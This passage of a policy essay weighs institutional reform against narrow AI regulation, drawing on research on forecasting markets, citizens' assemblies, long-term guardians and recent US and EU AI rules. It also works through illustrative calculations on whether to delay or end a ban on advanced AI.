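In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 events. The more accurate forecasters tended to be more intelligent, more open-minded and better informed about politics. A government that wants better forecasts can therefore select forecasters for these qualities as well as train them.

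These results are unusually strong for research on institutions, because the experiments were large and randomized and the forecasts were checked against what happened. But the average question stayed open for only 102 days, and the longest for 418. A forecaster who answers dozens of such questions a year soon learns whether they are overconfident, while someone who predicts the effects of a law over 50 years has to wait 50 years for a single result. The volunteers also answered questions that other people had chosen, whereas a government has to work out which dangers to ask about.

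### Accurate forecasts that nobody used

The intelligence agencies also had their own prediction market. In such a market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. If a share that pays $1 trades at 60 cents, the traders collectively think the event has about a 60% chance. The agencies' market opened on their classified network in 2010 and used points instead of money. It eventually collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people.

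Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared this market with traditional intelligence analysis. They posted 99 forecasts from 41 highly regarded reports as questions on the market. The reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence", so five experienced analysts read the reports and estimated the probabilities these phrases implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 0.114 closer to what happened. That is like giving an event that happened a 71% chance instead of 60%. Reading the reports did not make the analysts' own forecasts more accurate on average.

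The comparison may make the market look better than it is. A commentary, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (2019), objects that the traders chose to take part, so they may have been better forecasters than most analysts, and that they received clear feedback on their accuracy. Analysts who write reports often have to answer urgent requests and may get no chance to update their answers. Some readers also saw a report months after its publication, when the market had newer information. Stastny and Lehner asked them for another estimate that accounted for recent events, but had only one reader for 16 of the 99 questions. The study is decent evidence that the market could add something to the reports, but weaker evidence that crowds are better than experts working under the same conditions.

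The market's forecasts had almost no effect on intelligence reporting. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, cite an official's estimate that finished intelligence reports cited the market only 10 to 20 times in total, or at most once for every 9,500 forecasts. None of the officials they interviewed knew of any attempt to use the Good Judgment Project's forecast-combining methods in finished reports, although the agencies did circulate its training material.

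The market also had no permanent home. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint assessments, took it over for a time and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was outside their job of developing new methods, and funding ended in 2020.

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out what had gone wrong. They linked 60% of the answers to bureaucratic politics, such as analysts' fear of losing status or being blamed for wrong forecasts. They linked 56% to a lack of interest in numerical probabilities, 48% to ignorance of how accurate the methods were, and only 8% to the methods being hard to use or understand. These figures are rough because the researchers found many of the interviewees through their own contacts and based the categories on answers about how to make future projects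 last. They also counted an answer towards an explanation if any one of the three researchers thought it fitted.

Still, the interviews suggest that more accurate forecasts would not have saved the market, because officials also needed a reason to use it. The same problem exists outside government. Samotin and colleagues cite a study in which telling homeowners about their flood risk had almost no effect on whether they bought flood insurance.

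Supporters of crowd forecasting still think it could be extremely valuable. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a Federation of American Scientists proposal to bring it back into the intelligence agencies, quotes Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation. He observes that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost trillions of dollars, so improving forecasts by even one percentage point would be worth tens of billions. But a better forecast saves money only if it changes a decision. Suppose a president will go to war if the chance that an enemy has a secret weapon is above 50%. Correcting the estimate from 80% to 70% would make it more accurate, but the president would still go to war.

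### Deliberation by ordinary citizens

A government can use forecasts to learn what is likely to happen, but not to decide what its aims should be. One way to improve those aims is to give a random group of citizens time, information and access to experts, and then ask for their advice. Many countries have tried this through citizens' assemblies. In a deliberative poll, a related method, organisers survey a random sample of people before and after a discussion to see how their opinions change.

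The best-known example is the assembly of 100 people that Ireland set up in 2016 to consider abortion, climate change, population ageing and other subjects. Tyler John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, credit its discussions with prompting the referendum that removed the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and with doing much to shape the country's climate plan. They also cite research on deliberative polls as evidence that discussion can reduce partisan division and help people agree on controversial subjects.

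Unlike the prediction market, the Irish assembly had a political effect, probably in part because politicians wanted help with a question they found dangerous to answer themselves. The assembly gave them a recommendation from people who did not face re-election, and the referendum left the final decision to voters. A government that has already made up its mind has less reason to listen to an assembly.

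However, researchers cannot score an assembly's conclusions as they can a forecast. They can find out whether the members changed their minds, became less divided or learned more facts, but none of these proves that the members ended up with better aims. People who admire the abortion recommendation mostly do so because they agree with it. Ireland might also have lifted its ban without the assembly. And citizens could draw on their own experience of the subjects it discussed, but that experience would help them much less with the rights of digital minds or the ownership of other star systems.

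### Advisers and guardians for the future

Some governments have created permanent bodies to look further ahead. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which operated from 1972 to 1995, produced about 750 studies on subjects from health to space technology. In a 1990 survey, 91% of congressional staff rated its reports "useful" to "very useful". According to an analysis cited by John and MacAskill, the office's work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion.

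Congress abolished the office anyway. The savings figure comes from one analysis, and staff may call a report useful without changing anything in response. But if the figure is even roughly right, an office can give valuable advice that people act on and still be abolished. The benefits of good advice are spread across the country, and few voters will punish a politician for closing the office that provided it.

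Bodies that directly represent future generations have also been short-lived. Israel had a commissioner for future generations from 2001 to 2006, and Hungary had one from 2008 to 2012. John and MacAskill conclude that bodies with a veto or similar power are still too partisan to survive a change of government. Wales has a weaker commissioner, who under a 2015 law can advise public bodies and review their plans but cannot overrule them.

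Two abolished offices are too few to establish a rule, but they illustrate a difficulty. Politicians can easily ignore a guardian with no power, but they have a reason to get rid of one that can block popular projects. An office that had to protect a ban on advanced AI for 200 years would face about fifty elections if one were held every four years. Even with a 95% chance of surviving each election, it would have only about an 8% chance of surviving them all.

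### Proposals for reform

John and MacAskill divide the causes of political short-sightedness into three kinds. Politicians may know too little about the future, care too little about it, or work under rules that punish them for acting on it. Elections reward quick and visible benefits, budgets often look only a few years ahead, and voters have little reason to trust a promise that the next government can break. Their reforms address different causes:

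- Research institutes inside government would study long-term trends and the effects of policies. They would choose their own subjects, and the legislature might have to read their reports and respond.
- A "futures assembly" would be a permanent citizens' assembly of 50 to 250 people, chosen at random and paid about as much as legislators. Members would serve for about two years and advise the government on behalf of future generations.
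- Posterity impact assessments would require lawmakers to publish the expected long-term effects of major bills, much as developers must report on environmental damage. In a stricter version, lawmakers would have to pay for insurance against the harm they expected to cause.
- An upper house of the legislature would represent only future generations, and no bill could become law without its consent.

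John and MacAskill think governments could introduce the first three immediately, and say strong evidence supports them. That overstates the evidence for the futures assembly, since no government had ever created one. The evidence comes from ordinary citizens' assemblies, whose members, unlike those of a futures assembly, could consult the people affected by their advice.

They present the upper house as much more speculative. Its members' pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out decades later, possibly as judged by the members then serving. Each generation would know that a later one would judge how fairly it had treated its predecessors. This would give members a personal reason to think ahead, but only within their own lifetimes. A member who joined at 40 and received a final pension decision at 70 would have a 30-year horizon, which is long for a politician but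 much shorter than a delay of centuries. And if values got worse over time, the scheme would reward members for pleasing worse judges.

Patel objects to some of the diagnosis as well as the remedies. John and MacAskill call it a bias when politicians rely on what worked in the recent past instead of forecasting the future. Patel replies that this can be a reasonable philosophy, because people often solve problems in ways nobody could have predicted. In the 1970s, many experts expected oil production to peak by the 1990s. He thinks a government institute for the long term would have recommended stockpiling foreign oil, which would have made heating and transport unaffordable for the poorest people.

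Commenters answered that optimism looks wise only in hindsight. New varieties of wheat and rice prevented the food shortages people had feared, but nobody could have counted on them in advance. This is a good reply to the claim that problems will solve themselves, but it does not justify drastic action on an uncertain forecast, let alone forced sterilisation. The two sides could agree on an institute that publishes probabilities, records its mistakes and recommends measures that governments can reverse.

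Patel also worries that posterity impact assessments would let almost anyone challenge a project in court. He would prefer a single agency to enforce them, because its head can lose their job for unreasonable decisions, whereas a whole court system is hard to correct. One commenter suggested starting with projects that have a definite goal, such as making a safety technology cheap, and not requiring people to use it until it works. Most people accept rules requiring smoke alarms, for example, because the benefit is obvious.

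Special institutions for future people could help even if voters already care about the future, because people can support a principle before they consistently act on it, and a law can strengthen the principle as well as enforce it. This is a reply to the more basic objection that such institutions are unnecessary if voters care about the future and will never be created if they don't. The same objection would have counted against giving women the vote. A harder problem is that future people cannot correct their representatives. Almost any group could claim that its policies would benefit future people, and living citizens might lose trust in a government that let groups block laws by making such claims.

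Another option is to improve government in general, without giving the future any special role. This would avoid the problem of deciding who represents people not yet born, and people could see sooner whether a reform worked. But a government can succeed in the short term by making the future worse. For example, it could boost the economy for a few years by spending everyone's pension savings, and most ordinary measures of its performance would be excellent until people needed their pensions.

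Better voting systems are one such general reform. As Forethought notes, most democracies let each voter choose only one candidate, although decades of research have produced better methods, such as approval voting, in which people mark every candidate they find acceptable. Almost no major institution has adopted these methods, so, as with the prediction market, knowing about a better method has not been enough to get it widely used. Any change to the rules also changes who wins, and the people who would have to approve it won under the old ones.

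Founders Pledge is cautious about the whole field. It is unsure how much short-sightedness harms the long-term future, or how much these reforms would reduce it. It warns that concern for future generations could become identified with one political party, which would make every later reform harder, and that funding weak organisations could draw attention away from better ones. It recommends starting with research and building credibility with governments. It also sees advantages in working with small, well-run countries, where a mistake would do less damage and other countries might copy a success. This advice suits a field in which nobody yet knows what works, but it assumes there is time to spend years learning.

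### Whether societies grow wiser with time

A delay might make civilisation wiser even without deliberate reform, if societies tend to improve on their own. Governments have abolished chattel slavery and about half of all countries are democracies, which is evidence of moral progress. In an essay in *The Long View* (Cargill and John, 2021), a collection on the long-term future, Cargill calls this progress stunning but denies that it was inevitable. She finds many examples of moral collapse in history, and attributes much of the improvement to small numbers of determined people.

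The eighteenth-century English reformer John Howard had been a prisoner of war in France. When he later became responsible for a county prison, he found people in heavy chains and others still locked up after being acquitted because they couldn't pay the jailer's fees. He spent a year visiting nearly every county jail in England and Wales and took his evidence to Parliament, which passed two reform acts. Cases like his suggest that progress depends on people who are free to investigate abuses and a government willing to listen. A delay to advanced AI enforced by a repressive state could remove both.

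Other trends are less encouraging. The main international measures of democracy have fallen worldwide for more than a decade. In another essay in the collection, the astronomer Martin Rees points out that medieval masons worked on cathedrals that would take a century to finish, while modern planning rarely looks more than a decade or two ahead. He thinks this is because medieval people expected their grandchildren to live much as they did, not because they were wiser. We expect drastic change and use it as an excuse not to plan. If he is right, a long delay of advanced AI might lead people to plan a little further ahead by making the future more predictable.

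Commenters in the online exchange disagreed about how long societies take to improve. The commenter who would have relaxed a decades-old ban saw no clear reason to expect civilisation to become saner over the next century. Another conceded that societies do not always improve over centuries but thought they do over millennia, "at least the last few ones", and so suggested waiting one or two thousand years instead of 200.

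A simple model shows how both could be right. Suppose that wisdom rises by one unit per century on average, but that the change in any particular century varies around this average with a standard deviation of three units. After n centuries, the expected gain is n units and the standard deviation is 3√n. If the changes follow a bell curve and are independent, the chance that civilisation has become wiser is

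Φ(√n/3)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In the table, the last column assumes that reforms double the average gain to two units per century.

| Length of wait | Chance of being wiser without reform | Chance of being wiser with reform |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 63% | 75% |
| 200 years | 68% | 83% |
| 1,000 years | 85% | 98% |
| 2,000 years | 93% | almost certain |

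These numbers are invented, but they show how a real upward trend could be hard to see in a single century and fairly reliable over a millennium. They also show why waiting longer may be a poor way to benefit from that trend. If the background risk is 2% a decade, civilisation has about a 67% chance of surviving 200 years and only a 13% chance of surviving 1,000. The chance that it survives and becomes wiser is therefore about 46% after 200 years and 11% after 1,000. Reforms that doubled the rate of improvement would raise the 200-year figure to about 55%, without another 800 years of risk.

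The model assumes that the average gain in wisdom is above zero, which is the point in dispute. If it were zero, the chance of being wiser would stay at 50% however long civilisation waited. "The last few" millennia provide only two or three observations, all from a single history. People also judge the past by present values, so most societies would probably see history as leading up to themselves. The abolition of slavery is a strong counterexample to complete scepticism, because the improvement is so large and the arguments for it are so good. But one or two clear cases cannot establish a general law of progress.

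Some institutions last long enough to preserve what people learn. Founders Pledge mentions Iceland's parliament, which dates from 930 and met regularly for nearly a thousand years, and Al-Azhar University in Cairo, which dates from 970. Such long-lived institutions are rare, and their age does not show that institutions become wiser over time.

### AI as an aid and a threat to judgement

Existing AI, or AI that developers could build during a slowdown, may change how quickly institutions improve. Forethought suggests that it could check facts, make forecasts, advise politicians and help countries negotiate. It could also let voters express their views in much more detail than a single mark on a ballot, and simulations could test new ways of making decisions before anyone adopts them. Forethought does not report trials showing that these proposals work.

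AI could also make judgement worse. People might face more new ideas than they could take in. AI could produce sophisticated arguments for false claims as easily as for true ones. Whoever first controlled a highly persuasive system might gain great political power. People might also not know which AI systems to trust.

AI advice could also make a group's average forecast less accurate, even while improving each person's forecast. Averaging works well when people make different mistakes, because their errors tend to cancel. As an invented example, suppose 100 people each have a typical error of 10 percentage points, and their errors are independent. The error of their average is about one point. Now suppose they all consult the same AI, which halves each person's typical error to five points but gives their errors a correlation of 0.5. The error of the average rises to about 3.6 points. Using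 several AI systems with different training would help, provided the systems did not make the same mistakes.

Forethought thinks society is more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much. Officials may distrust it, rules on privacy and purchasing may keep it out of government, and events may move too fast for people to get used to it. The intelligence agencies ignored the prediction market, a promising tool, for ten years, which supports Forethought's view. Forethought proposes an independent agency to rate AI models on whether they are accurate, reason well, recognise when they are making things up and avoid statements that are true but misleading.

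Such ratings would be most convincing for short-term forecasts. Suppose one AI is right 80% of the time and another 60%. If both answer the same 50 yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, the more accurate one will almost always get more right. An agency could ask the questions in January and have a useful ranking by summer.

Nobody can run that test on what a good future would look like, so ratings would not settle Dai's worry that AI advice on philosophy might exploit people's judgement. A rating agency could check whether an AI adviser argued clearly and consistently and was honest about its uncertainty. But an honest adviser can still be wrong, and people would be more likely to believe its mistakes because it was honest.

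Forethought nevertheless wants donors to pay for large amounts of AI research on philosophy and long-term strategy as soon as it is good enough. Dai is concerned about how anyone would know when it is good enough. Some strategic questions can be divided into parts that people can check, such as whether a hidden data centre would be detected under a treaty or how a similar law worked elsewhere. AI can already help with those parts. For the moral judgements that remain, the safest advice would leave room for people to change their minds, so that a government that acts on a bad argument can still correct the mistake.

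## Institutional investment compared with narrow regulation

A campaigner with limited money and influence has to decide whether to push harder for wiser institutions or for stricter AI rules. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead places such efforts on a spectrum from broad to targeted. A targeted effort aims at a specific result, such as preventing an asteroid from hitting the Earth. A broad one, such as better education for talented young people, relies on good effects that nobody can foresee in detail. Teaching children to be good stewards of the future lies in between.

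*Broad vs. narrow interventions*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good, says an effort can be broad because it works along many paths or because each path has many steps. Promoting peace involves many of both. A rule that makes companies test their AI models involves few of either, since the company runs the test, finds a danger and holds the model back. Training civil servants to assess AI takes more steps but still mostly affects a single risk.

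### The case for broad investment

Better institutions could help against every risk. On Ord's estimates, AI carries about a 10% risk of existential catastrophe this century, and everything else combined carries about 8.7%. A reform that cut every risk by a little over a twentieth would therefore do as much good as a rule that cut AI risk by a tenth. The advantage of the broader reform is modest because AI accounts for more than half the total risk.

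Reform could also help against dangers that nobody has thought of. In a passage quoted on the EA Forum, Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads a story about a telephone and wants people in the future to have good long-distance communication. He knows too little to design a telephone, so he would do better to become a teacher or defend science against its political and religious enemies. The essayist Gwern Branwen applies the same reasoning to existential risk. Someone in 1500 who devoted his life to preventing the end of the world would have studied the Devil, when he could have contributed to science or economic growth.

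Institutions may raise the value of the future as well as the chance of survival. In the earlier example, with an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 20% of the best, raising value given survival by a quarter of a percentage point does as much good as raising the chance of survival by a whole point. Beckstead uses the US Constitution to show how long such effects can last. It still shapes government policy, though the particular group of men who wrote it could easily have written something different. But people may know that a decision will matter for a long time without knowing which choice will turn out best, so Beckstead favours indirect methods such as better education, science and political systems. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) also includes better moral values and institutions among the possible ways to help the far future.

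Finally, somebody has to decide when a delay should end. A test can show that a model is dangerous, but people still have to decide how much danger to accept. A government with poor judgement might launch advanced AI too early, or never.

### The case for narrow rules

The telephone example is less convincing when the danger is already visible. Ord replies, according to EA Forum, that most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since the mid-twentieth century. Nobody in 1500 could have studied them, but researchers today can examine AI systems directly. The comparison with 1500 is therefore a good argument for broad work if advanced AI is 200 years away, but a weak one if it is ten years away.

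Narrow rules address the largest single risk in Ord's estimates, and people can partly check whether they work. An inspector can find out within months whether a company tested its models and whether it released one that failed. Showing that the tests made a catastrophe less likely is much harder, but the steps between the test and the lower risk are few and clear. Officials can also check the vote count under a new voting system, but many uncertain steps separate a correct count from safer AI.

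Narrow rules can also be passed sooner than broad institutional reforms. California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, and the state had passed a milder one by the end of 2025. Few institutional reforms could go from defeat to law in a year, and fewer still could change how a government makes decisions in that time.

### Objections to institutional work

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks improving institutions is a good goal but concentrates on something else for two reasons. AI may arrive before reforms can have much effect, which he considers a big problem. He also finds it very hard to identify a reform that would improve decisions in general, since nobody can predict the long-run effects of a new voting system, for example, as circumstances change. He would rather work out which specific measures would reduce the biggest risks, then look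 for institutional changes that would help governments judge those measures and act on them.

Reformers can choose among institutional reforms by starting from specific risks. For example, someone who concluded that governments must be able to stop a dangerous training run would look for reforms that gave officials the expertise and authority to do so. But this method depends on having the right list of risks, so it gives up much of the protection against unforeseen dangers that made broad institutional work attractive.

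Another objection is that everyone already has reason to want better government, so thinking about the year 3000 would probably not change what opponents of authoritarian rule do. One critic who makes this argument points out that a single space agency could remove most of the danger from asteroids for roughly the price of a bridge, whereas each generation has to do its own part in keeping government good. Ord adds that broad efforts already receive tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted ones. If each doubling of funding does the same amount of good, broad work would have to be tens of thousands of times more important for an extra donation to do as much good there as in targeted work.

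However, wanting something doesn't guarantee that anyone will provide it. Everyone benefits from better government, but the people who campaign for it bear the burden, and the politicians who would have to approve a reform may lose from it. The US intelligence agencies had strong reasons to want accurate forecasts, yet they let their prediction market close. The objection would also count against AI safety rules, since everyone has reason to want to survive. The funding comparison depends on what counts as broad. Governments spend vast sums on schools, but that is weak evidence of how much an extra million would achieve if spent on testing new ways of making decisions.

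Some people who share Karnofsky's worries about AI want much bolder experiments. They argue that if existing governments handled Covid-19 badly and seem likely to handle AI worse, donors should test new institutions as well as seek influence in the old ones. Their suggestions include charter cities, which have their own laws, and liquid democracy, in which voters can lend their votes to people they trust. Another is futarchy, in which voters choose a country's goals and prediction markets identify the policies most likely to achieve them. Many of these experiments would fail, but other governments might copy the successes.

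As an invented example, suppose donors fund 20 experiments, each with a 5% chance of finding a much better way to govern. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. If a major power then has a 10% chance of adopting the new method before advanced AI arrives, the programme has about a 6% chance of helping. Funding 40 experiments would raise this to only about 9%, while doubling the chance of adoption would raise it to about 13%. The intelligence agencies' experience suggests adoption is the harder part. Supporters of the experiments accept that AI may arrive before the experiments can help, but hope they will help if AI comes later or reform goes faster than expected.

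### How much time a reform needs

To illustrate the timing objection, suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rule cuts transition risk by one percentage point no matter when advanced AI arrives. A reform would cut it by four points, but only if it has 20 years to take effect. If the chance of having 20 years is q, the reform cuts risk by 4q points on average, so it is better than the rule only if q is above 25%.

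| Chance of having 20 years | Value of the rule | Value of the reform |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 point | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 40% | 1 point | 1.6 points |
| 90% | 1 point | 3.6 points |

Delay and reform can therefore be complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. If a delay raises the chance of having 20 years from 10% to 40%, the reform's value rises from 0.4 to 1.6 points, more than the rule's. The reform also adds 1.2 points to the value of the delay, on top of whatever safety researchers achieve in the extra time. But a campaigner who gives up on rules for AI because of this may be making a mistake, since the delay probably depends on such a rule and the reform is worth only 0.4 points without the delay.

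Some well-informed people put the chance of having 20 years below 25%. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that the chance of superintelligence within 20 years was upwards of 80%, and perhaps 90%. That leaves a 10–20% chance of a longer wait, so the reform would be worth 0.4 to 0.8 points. AI that only matches people would presumably arrive sooner. Ball has no obvious motive to exaggerate the urgency, since he opposes most proposals to regulate AI and thinks an AI is unlikely to turn against humanity.

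If the AI Futures Project's forecast of an intelligence explosion in 2027 is right, there would be no time for a 20-year reform unless governments imposed a delay. Companies also report that AI is speeding up their research. In February 2026, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a post on Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, quoted OpenAI's claim that many of its researchers and engineers considered their jobs fundamentally different from two months earlier. OpenAI was describing its own product, but its claim is some reason to expect less time. Someone who thinks advanced AI has an even chance of taking more than 20 years should reach the opposite conclusion, because the reform would be worth two points.

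The 25% threshold also depends on the reform doing nothing until year 20. If its benefit grew steadily by 0.2 points a year, it would match the rule after five years and be worth twice as much after ten. Ball's best guess for general superintelligence was five to ten years, or a little longer, so on this assumption the reform would be at least as good as the rule even without a delay. Hiring engineers to work in government might help gradually in this way, while a new voting system might do little until it had changed who stood for office. But if the reform has only an even chance of working at all, and brings no benefit before year 20, the required chance of having 20 years doubles to 50%.

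### Whether rules can come too early

The illustration also favors the rule by assuming that a rule written today will still work when advanced AI arrives. Ball doubts this. He told 80,000 Hours that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that an early choice can be hard to change even if it turns out badly. His example is open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. If a few AI companies became enormously powerful, open models might be one of the best ways to spread that power, and early safety rules could suppress them. Ball admits that open models might turn out to be terrible, and he thinks nobody knows enough yet to take ambitious steps in either direction.

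Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarises how early rules could go wrong. They might focus on rogue AI when the real problem was the concentration of power. They might apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power when it would be better to regulate companies. They might give authority to bodies that AI companies later captured.

Ball's objection applies to some institutional reforms too. He expects advanced AI to change the nature of government itself, so he sees little point in extending ageing institutions to cover it before anyone knows what new ones will be possible. He made these arguments before joining OpenAI, where he is building a team to shape the company's policy on frontier AI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. The company has a direct interest in which rules governments adopt, but his arguments still have to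 be judged on their merits.

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, supports his worry about wrong targets. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and changing that threshold would have required a new law. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but it shows how quickly a fixed threshold can become outdated.

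Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to regulate before they impose strict rules. They argue from four premises:

- AI could transform society within ten years, as much as the industrial revolution did or more.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or how best to manage it.
- A technology with major military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the expertise that good oversight requires.

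If these arguments are right, governments should start collecting information, hiring experts and testing models now, and put off costly restrictions until they know what to restrict. The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock would spend almost unlimited public money on it. They say the spending would be worthwhile even if it had a 95% chance of being wasted.

Jones's figures lend this some support. At $10 million a life, cutting every American's risk of death by a hundredth of a percentage point is worth about $340 billion, and a 5% chance of doing so is worth about $17 billion. But a 5% chance of a much smaller improvement might be worth almost nothing, so justifying "almost unlimited" spending requires an estimate of how much each programme would achieve.

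The best reply to Ball is that waiting for clarity can mean acting too late. Wiblin suggested to him that passing rules early would leave time to see how they worked and improve them every year, and that AI is changing too fast for a perfect moment to arrive. For example, Ball himself opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025, partly because he saw from OpenAI's o1-preview how quickly AI was going to improve. That model, which reasons at length before answering, was released about a month after the final amendments to SB 1047. If the next surprise is larger, a government that only starts writing a law afterwards could be too late.

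Ball says the year's wait did little harm, since no catastrophe occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented. This is weak evidence, because even if going without the law had added a 1% risk of catastrophe that year, there would still have been a 99% chance that no such catastrophe occurred.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an early rule has a 60% chance of fitting the eventual danger. It removes one point of risk if it fits and adds half a point if it doesn't, because it gets in the way of something better. On average, it removes 0.4 points. A later rule with a 90% chance of fitting would remove 0.85 points on average if it arrived in time, so waiting is better only if the chance of it arriving in time is above about 47%. Ball can therefore be right about how often early rules fail and still be wrong to wait.

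Governments can also make rules easier to change. Winter and Bullock suggest duties that begin only when AI reaches a specified danger level, and definitions that a regulator can update without a new law. This gives officials more power and legislators less control, a drawback they accept. Deciding not to regulate can create path dependence too. In 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so Winter and Bullock think it would have struggled to undo the moratorium or replace the state laws it blocked.

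They argue against strict rules partly because new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. That history is a poor guide to the risk of extinction, because nobody would have survived to record a technology that killed everyone. They reply more convincingly to advocates of precaution that restrictions in democracies might not reduce the overall risk if authoritarian states continued the research. But this is a reason to make restrictions international as well as a reason to avoid them.

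A government that is better at regulating AI could also abuse its power. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their plan. They cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to them to be misusing emergency powers to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. They argue that skill at testing models is much harder to turn against citizens than the power to seize a company's technology.

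*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a larger role for the private sector, with private bodies certifying AI developers who volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. Private certifiers could probably adapt faster than a ministry, but the government would authorise and oversee them. As Winter and Bullock point out, that requires a capable public office, so even this proposal needs some investment in institutions.

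### Rules in late 2026

Existing AI rules are mostly about information. Under a code of practice for the European Union's AI Act, companies document how they will control serious risks and how each model complies, and sometimes send these documents to the regulator, the European AI Office. The Office has wide discretion over which general-purpose models count as posing "systemic risk", but it can't change the Act's focus on models instead of companies. It is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one.

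Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, now have laws on safety frameworks for frontier AI, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). The Californian and New York laws mainly require companies to publish their policies for dealing with catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 also protects employees who report such risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage them. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

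There is less settled law at the national level. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes how a White House executive order, a legislative blueprint from OpenAI and a bipartisan draft bill appeared within days of one another in early June. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September is voluntary. But ARI wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. If so, the strongest restriction in the country was also one of the least predictable. This is roughly what Winter and Bullock feared would happen if governments had to act before they were ready.

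It is too early to know whether any of these rules has made a catastrophe less likely. Leading companies were already publishing safety policies voluntarily, so the main effect of the state laws so far may be to stop them from quietly dropping the practice. The best evidence that inspection can help is METR and Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's safeguards, which took place outside these laws. OpenAI said it had made repairs after the review, but a single review cannot show how much risk such inspections remove.

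### Measures that serve both purposes

An independent auditor can find a dangerous fault this year and also help a government learn how AI companies work. The same is true of technical staff in government, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report incidents. These measures are narrow in that they concern AI, but they also improve a government's beliefs and its ability to act on them.

In the 20-year illustration, suppose that hiring technical staff cuts risk by 0.8 points immediately and by another two points if there are 20 years to build on their work. Hiring them is better than the rule if the chance of having 20 years is above 10%, and better than the slow reform if that chance is below 40%. With these invented numbers, someone who can't tell whether the chance is closer to 10% or 40% should hire the staff.

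Expert staff are most valuable if they are in place before a crisis. Robert Kennedy, who helped decide the American response to the Cuban missile crisis, thought the government would probably have acted much more aggressively if it had had 24 hours to decide instead of 13 days. Fast progress in AI could force decisions on a similar schedule, with no time to recruit people who understand the technology.

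Such measures need not burden companies much. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, so even a light requirement may not last without a proper legal basis. Winter and Bullock want Congress to give a legal basis and more funding to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. Its British counterpart receives roughly ten times as much. Higher pay would help both bodies compete for staff with AI companies, whose salaries can be many times those in government.

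Audits are also still limited. AI auditors see much less confidential information than auditors in more established industries, and testing a single model can miss dangers in how a company uses AI internally or makes decisions about safety. Giving auditors wider access would make a narrow rule more effective and keep the government better informed, whatever it later decided about delay.

### A world that already has a ban

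In the online exchange's scenario, a ban on advanced AI is already working, so reformers could improve institutions without first having to secure a 20-year delay.

Suppose advanced AI would have a 50% chance of going well if the ban ended now, and a testing rule would raise this to 51%. If the ban stayed for another 20 years, institutional reform would raise the chance to 54%, but civilisation would face 20 more years of background risk. The table uses the range suggested by the commenter who wanted to relax the ban.

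| Background risk per decade | Success if the ban ends now, with the rule | Success if the ban ends in 20 years, after the reform |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 51% | 52.9% |
| 2 points | 51% | 51.9% |
| 3 points | 51% | 50.8% |

On the impersonal view, improving the institutions is better unless background risk is near the top of that range, but the advantage is small and depends on the reform working. If the reform has only an even chance of success, waiting gives about a 50% chance of a good outcome with background risk at two points a decade, and ending the ban now is better. The commenter doubted that civilisation would become wiser, so their preference for loosening the ban was consistent with these numbers. On the person-affecting view, the case for ending the ban now is much stronger. At a death rate of 2.5% a year, about 40% of people now alive would die during the 20 years, and each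 person's chance of living to see a successful launch would fall from 51% to about a third.

The quality of the decision-makers matters more the longer the ban lasts. In *Superintelligence*, a debate on The Cognitive Revolution, Ball and the physicist Max Tegmark discuss a proposed moratorium on superintelligence that would last until there was broad scientific consensus and public support. Someone would have to judge whether scientists agreed and whether the public had accepted the risk. Companies and governments hoping to profit from an early end would have strong reasons to influence that judgement.

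Suppose a review body considers ending the ban every ten years for 200 years, and has a 5% chance each time of wrongly approving an unsafe system. The chance of at least one such mistake is about 64%. If better staff and procedures reduced the error rate to 1%, that chance would fall to about 18%. The body could avoid this kind of mistake by always refusing, but then the ban would become permanent and humanity might lose most of its future. Reform would have to make the reviewers better at recognising safe systems as well as dangerous ones.

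Reviewers would find both difficult without AI systems to study. Someone who wanted to improve the reviewers' judgement might therefore support loosening part of the ban early to allow supervised research on weaker systems, which could teach the reviewers what to look for. If the research began to look dangerous, they could stop it while the rest of the ban remained in place.
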